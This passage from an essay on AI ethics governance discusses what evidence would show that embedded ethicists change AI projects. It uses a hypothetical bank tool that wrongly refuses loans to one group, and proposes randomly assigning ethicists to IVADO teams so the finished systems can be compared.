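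Insiders need to show that they have changed something, and a seat on a committee is poor evidence of that. Better evidence would be a dated plan from before the ethicist's advice, the advice itself, and the plan that followed, with some reason to think the team would not have made the change anyway. It also helps if the change was costly. Suppose the bank's minutes showed that it had meant to keep its tool as it was, that an adviser objected to the wrongful refusals in group A, and that the bank then accepted 30 more defaults to reduce them. A company seldom gives up that much for appearances, although a lawyer's warning might have led to the same change.

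A comparison could rule out such explanations. If more IVADO project teams wanted an ethicist than the consortium could supply, it could assign the ethicists at random. Outside reviewers who did not know which teams had one could then compare the finished systems. Bretel recommends that organisations consider a major change to a project, or stop it, when they cannot limit its harms. Publishing a count of projects stopped for this reason would be simpler than running the comparison, though organisations have little incentive to do so.
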